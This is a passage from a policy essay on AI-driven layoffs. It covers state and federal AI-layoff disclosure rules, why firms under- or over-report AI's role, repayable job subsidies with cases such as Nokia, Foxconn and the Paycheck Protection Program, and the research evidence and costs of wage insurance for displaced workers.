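That is hard to believe. New York has about 6% of American jobs, so its proportionate share of the 54,836 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2025 would be around 3,300. Some of those cuts would have been too small to require a notice, but probably not all of them.

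The rules leave out a lot. Under New York's WARN Act, a mass layoff means laying off at least 250 full-time employees within 30 days, or at least 25 if they make up a third of the site (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*). The invented call centre laid off 70 of its 1,000 staff, which meets neither threshold. Unless another trigger applied, such as a plant closing, the firm could automate 400 jobs without filing anything.

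### Newer disclosure rules

California went further when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 951 on 30 September 2026. From July 2027, employers there must disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination, and the state will publish a summary every quarter. However, the law does not change the size thresholds, the 60-day notice period or the penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). Connecticut also began linking layoff notices to AI in October, Giella reports.

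New York's legislature has passed a broader measure, the AI Labor Information Act, which would require publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their workforce. In late August its sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). A separate bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), would add AI disclosure to the state's layoff-notice law.

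Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced the federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. Companies would have 30 days after each quarter to report how many employees they had laid off largely because of AI, according to CIO Dive. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Unveil Bill Requiring AI Layoff Reporting* adds that they would also report unfilled positions, hiring and retraining due to AI. Three House members introduced their version on 19 June 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Steven Horsford's *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026). Both were still bills in early December.

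| Rule | Status in 2026 | What employers report | Would it count redeployments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York layoff-notice question | In force since March 2025 | Whether automation contributed to a large layoff | No |
| Connecticut law | In force since October | Whether job cuts are connected to AI or other technology | No |
| California SB 951 | Signed; takes effect July 2027 | Whether AI caused a large layoff, relocation or termination | No |
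| New York AI Labor Information Act | Passed; awaiting signature in late August | Jobs lost, left unfilled and created because of AI; changes in hours | Not among the figures its sponsors list |
| Federal Clarity Act | Before Congress | Layoffs, unfilled jobs, hiring and retraining due to AI | Retraining only |

The New York and federal bills would at least reveal some of the jobs that firms remove through attrition. But none of these measures records how many of the people whose jobs disappeared moved to another one, which is what matters most for a redeployment promise.

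States could check fairly cheaply whether employers keep these promises. An employer would list the positions it removed and the people who held them. A year later, the state would check its unemployment-insurance records to see who employs those people. Anyone still on the employer's payroll must have moved to another job there, unless the employer listed a position it never removed. The employer would not have to say whether AI was the cause.

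### Why firms under-report and over-report AI

A company gains nothing by ticking the box in New York to admit that it has replaced people with AI. Admitting it risks the company's reputation, as Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* points out, and the company may also fear a dispute with its union. If the government ever adopted an automation tax, the company would have another reason to stay silent.

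The cause can also be unclear. Suppose an insurer loses a large client and lays off 100 claims clerks. In the past it would have rehired most of them when business recovered, but its AI software can now handle the extra claims. The insurer could honestly answer yes or no to New York's question, because the layoffs began with the lost client but became permanent because of AI. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox."

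Companies have the opposite incentive when they address investors. A chief executive who blames AI for job cuts sounds more modern and efficient than one who blames falling sales or earlier over-hiring. The same company could therefore exaggerate AI's role on an earnings call and leave it out of a state form.

By Challenger's count, employers attributed 142,393 American job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, 21% of the total. About 21,000 of those came in November, after three months that the firm described as quiet. A few large announcements can change a monthly total, and so can a change in what executives think investors want to hear, so the increase probably doesn't mean that AI stopped replacing workers in the autumn and then started again.

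If workers displaced by AI qualified for extra public benefits, employers would also have an incentive to cite AI to soften layoffs that had other causes, and their staff would have good reason to agree.

### Subsidies that employers must repay

A government can give an employer a financial reason to keep its promise by paying it to retain workers and demanding repayment if it cuts their jobs. In one version of the call-centre example, the firm gained $4.5 million by breaking its promise and lost trust worth $3.7 million. The government could offer that firm $10,000 for each of the 250 people who need another job, repayable for anyone it dismisses. If the firm dismissed the 100 people it has no vacancy for, it would have to repay $1 million. Its gain from breaking the promise would fall to $3.5 million, less than the value of the lost trust, so it would keep the promise.

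The government pays $2.5 million in this example, of which $1.5 million covers people the firm would have redeployed anyway. Each additional person kept costs $25,000. That could be a good bargain compared with what a long-serving worker loses in a layoff, but only if the government sets the amount well and collects repayments.

Recovering subsidies from a company that breaks a promise about jobs can be difficult. In 2008 Nokia announced that it would close its phone factory in Bochum, Germany, which employed about 2,300 people, and move the work to Romania. The state of North Rhine-Westphalia demanded that Nokia repay about €60 million in subsidies and interest, arguing that the company had employed fewer people than it had agreed to. Nokia eventually paid €20 million towards creating new jobs in the area. Many jobs disappear when companies go bankrupt, and a bankrupt company may repay even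 less.

Paying companies only after they meet their targets avoids this problem. In 2017 Wisconsin offered the electronics maker Foxconn roughly $3 billion for a factory with up to 13,000 jobs, but made the tax credits depend on yearly targets. Foxconn missed the targets and did not get the credits. In 2021 it accepted a new deal for up to $80 million tied to 1,454 jobs. But local governments had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on land and infrastructure, which they could not easily recover.

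The largest American experiment of this kind was the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent businesses, most of them small, about $800 billion during the pandemic. The government cancelled the debt if a business spent enough of the money on pay and broadly kept its staff, and it cancelled the great majority of the loans. The economist David Autor and his colleagues estimated that only 23% to 34% of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs, and that each job kept for a year cost between $169,000 and $258,000. The programme had to move fast in an emergency, so a slower, more targeted one could do better.

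Airlines faced a stricter condition. In return for $25 billion in payroll support, passenger carriers could not lay anyone off involuntarily before 1 October 2020. On that day, American and United began furloughing about 32,000 people. Much like Volkswagen's fixed-term guarantees, the condition worked only until it expired.

Large companies make most of the well-known redeployment promises, but they may also be the wrong ones to subsidise. Chiara Criscuolo, Ralf Martin, Henry Overman and John Van Reenen studied British investment grants meant to support jobs and found that the grants raised employment only at small firms, while large firms took the money without expanding.

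### Protecting the worker whatever the employer promises

Even among firms that make the costly promise in the Bayesian example, a fifth fail most of their affected staff. The promise also covers only a company's own employees, so it does nothing for contractors' employees or workers at firms that never made one. Support that workers are entitled to regardless of employer avoids both problems. It doesn't require a government to guess which executives are sincere, and it still works in a recession.

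Support of this kind can also be available whatever the cause of a job loss. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* gives the example of radiologists, whom many people once expected AI to replace. A government wage subsidy for them would have gone to the wrong people. The article recommends preparing unemployment insurance for any economic shock. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* likewise recommends a stronger safety net for people who lose a job "for any reason".

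Others prefer a scheme specific to AI. Marinescu's *Resilient by Design* proposes an "AI Adjustment Insurance" that would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. It also proposes a small cash payment to everyone, financed by a tax on the digital sector, which the government could increase if jobs became scarce across the economy. This would direct more money to the people AI harms, but someone would have to decide who they are. If eligibility had depended on employers' answers to New York's question, no worker laid off in that first year would have qualified.

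One compromise is to assess the risk of automation by occupation instead of judging each layoff. The Aspen Institute describes a proposal by Andrew Stettner of the Century Foundation for a commission that would publish a yearly list of occupations at high risk of automation. Workers in those occupations would get benefits faster after a sudden wave of job losses. Employers would not have to admit that automation caused a layoff, though the commission could repeat the mistake made about radiologists.

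Longer notice would also help, whatever the cause. Swedish employers give up to six months' notice, and more than 85% of displaced workers there find a job within a year, compared with about half in the United States, according to the Aspen Institute. Sweden also gives these workers much more help finding work, so the notice period explains only part of the difference.

### Evidence on wage insurance

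Wage insurance tops up the pay of displaced workers whose new jobs pay less than their old ones. If a worker who earned $60,000 takes a job at $45,000, a scheme that pays half the difference for two years would give her $7,500 a year, or $15,000 in total.

The best evidence comes from *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024), which studies Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for people who lost their jobs because of international trade. Participants normally had to train while they received extended unemployment benefits. Those aged 50 or over could instead choose wage insurance, which required no training and paid up to half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years.

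Someone who loses a job at 50 is much like someone who loses one at 49, so comparing people just above and below the cutoff reveals the effect of being eligible. The difficulty is that disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which leads some people to stop working. To remove that effect, Hyman and colleagues looked at displaced workers whose applications to the trade programme the government had rejected. Suppose employment rose by six percentage points at age 50 among approved workers and fell by four among rejected ones. The effect of wage insurance would then be ten points. (These numbers are invented.)

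The study covers 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, but the difference disappeared after four years. During those four years, they earned over $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, a gain of about 26% over the $68,630 average for similar workers just too young to qualify.

Most of the gain came from eligible workers returning to work sooner. They spent nearly four fewer months out of work over the four years. The study found no sign that they accepted lower wages, although critics had worried that a subsidy for lower pay would push people into bad jobs. Nor did they move into growing industries more often, which some supporters had hoped they would.

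The programme paid for itself, because the government saved on unemployment benefits and collected more tax than it spent on the subsidy. That might not be true of a much larger programme, because a worker who takes a vacancy sooner may take it from another displaced worker. Hyman and colleagues did not measure this effect.

Other trials were less encouraging, partly because of their rules. A randomised trial in Canada offered 75% of lost pay for two years but required people to find full-time work within 26 weeks, and it had only modest effects. More than 40% of the eligible Americans who found work took longer than 26 weeks. A German scheme made people apply before they started the new job, and few did. The earlier *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) used records from Virginia and found that wage insurance and training may have similar effects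 in the long run. Wage insurance still gets people back to work sooner.

### Costs and objections

In 2005, Brookings' *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* put the cost of a national scheme at about $3.5 billion a year. The scheme would have paid half of workers' lost earnings for two years, up to $10,000 a year. Inflation alone would raise the annual cost to nearly $6 billion today.

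Recent figures give a result of the same order of magnitude. About 1.1 million Americans a year lose a job they have held for at least three years. If two-thirds find work and half of those earn less, about 730,000 people would be receiving payments at any time. If their pay had fallen by $10,000 on average, the subsidy would cost about $3.7 billion a year. Both the cost and the need would rise quickly if AI displaced several times as many people.

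Wage insurance now has a wide range of supporters. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* combines it with a national minimum for unemployment benefits that would expand automatically when layoffs rise. Anthropic included it in a policy framework for a milder rise in unemployment, according to The Job's *Economic Stabilizers*, though an AI company has an interest in taxpayers covering the cost of displacement. Robert Litan, who has promoted the idea for decades, proposed a costed scheme in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (2026).

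Equitable Growth, a research organisation in Washington, has argued for acting early. Its March paper on the lessons of past programmes (Equitable Growth, 2026) recommended combining compensation with help in finding new work, collecting better data on where displacement happens, and considering support for particular places. In July it published *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), published in November, sets out its policy proposals and argues that uncertainty about the speed and scale of displacement is not a reason to delay.

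That argument is stronger for wage insurance than for most other spending. A government that builds training centres for a wave of layoffs that never comes has wasted the money. Wage insurance pays out only when people lose a job and take a lower-paid one, so it costs little if the layoffs don't happen.

Solon and Gramm (2026), in *Government Won't Help AI Job Transition*, argue that earlier programmes did little for displaced workers, raised costs for everyone else and could leave millions idle. The weak results of some federal training support their first point. But the risk of idleness applies least to wage insurance, because people have to work to receive it.

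A more serious limitation of wage insurance is the size of the payment. The worker in the example would receive $15,000, while the average long-term loss for someone earning $60,000 was $102,600 in the American research on layoffs. She would also gain from returning to work sooner, but a job with her old employer at her old pay would usually be worth far more. Wage insurance also doesn't help a graduate whom nobody hires.

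Wage insurance could also make layoffs easier to justify, since an employer could point to the public scheme when it let people go. Unemployment insurance in the United States partly addresses this problem, because employers that lay off more people generally pay a higher tax rate. If wage insurance worked the same way, each layoff would cost the employer more, and a firm that moved someone to another job would avoid the charge whether or not it had promised to.
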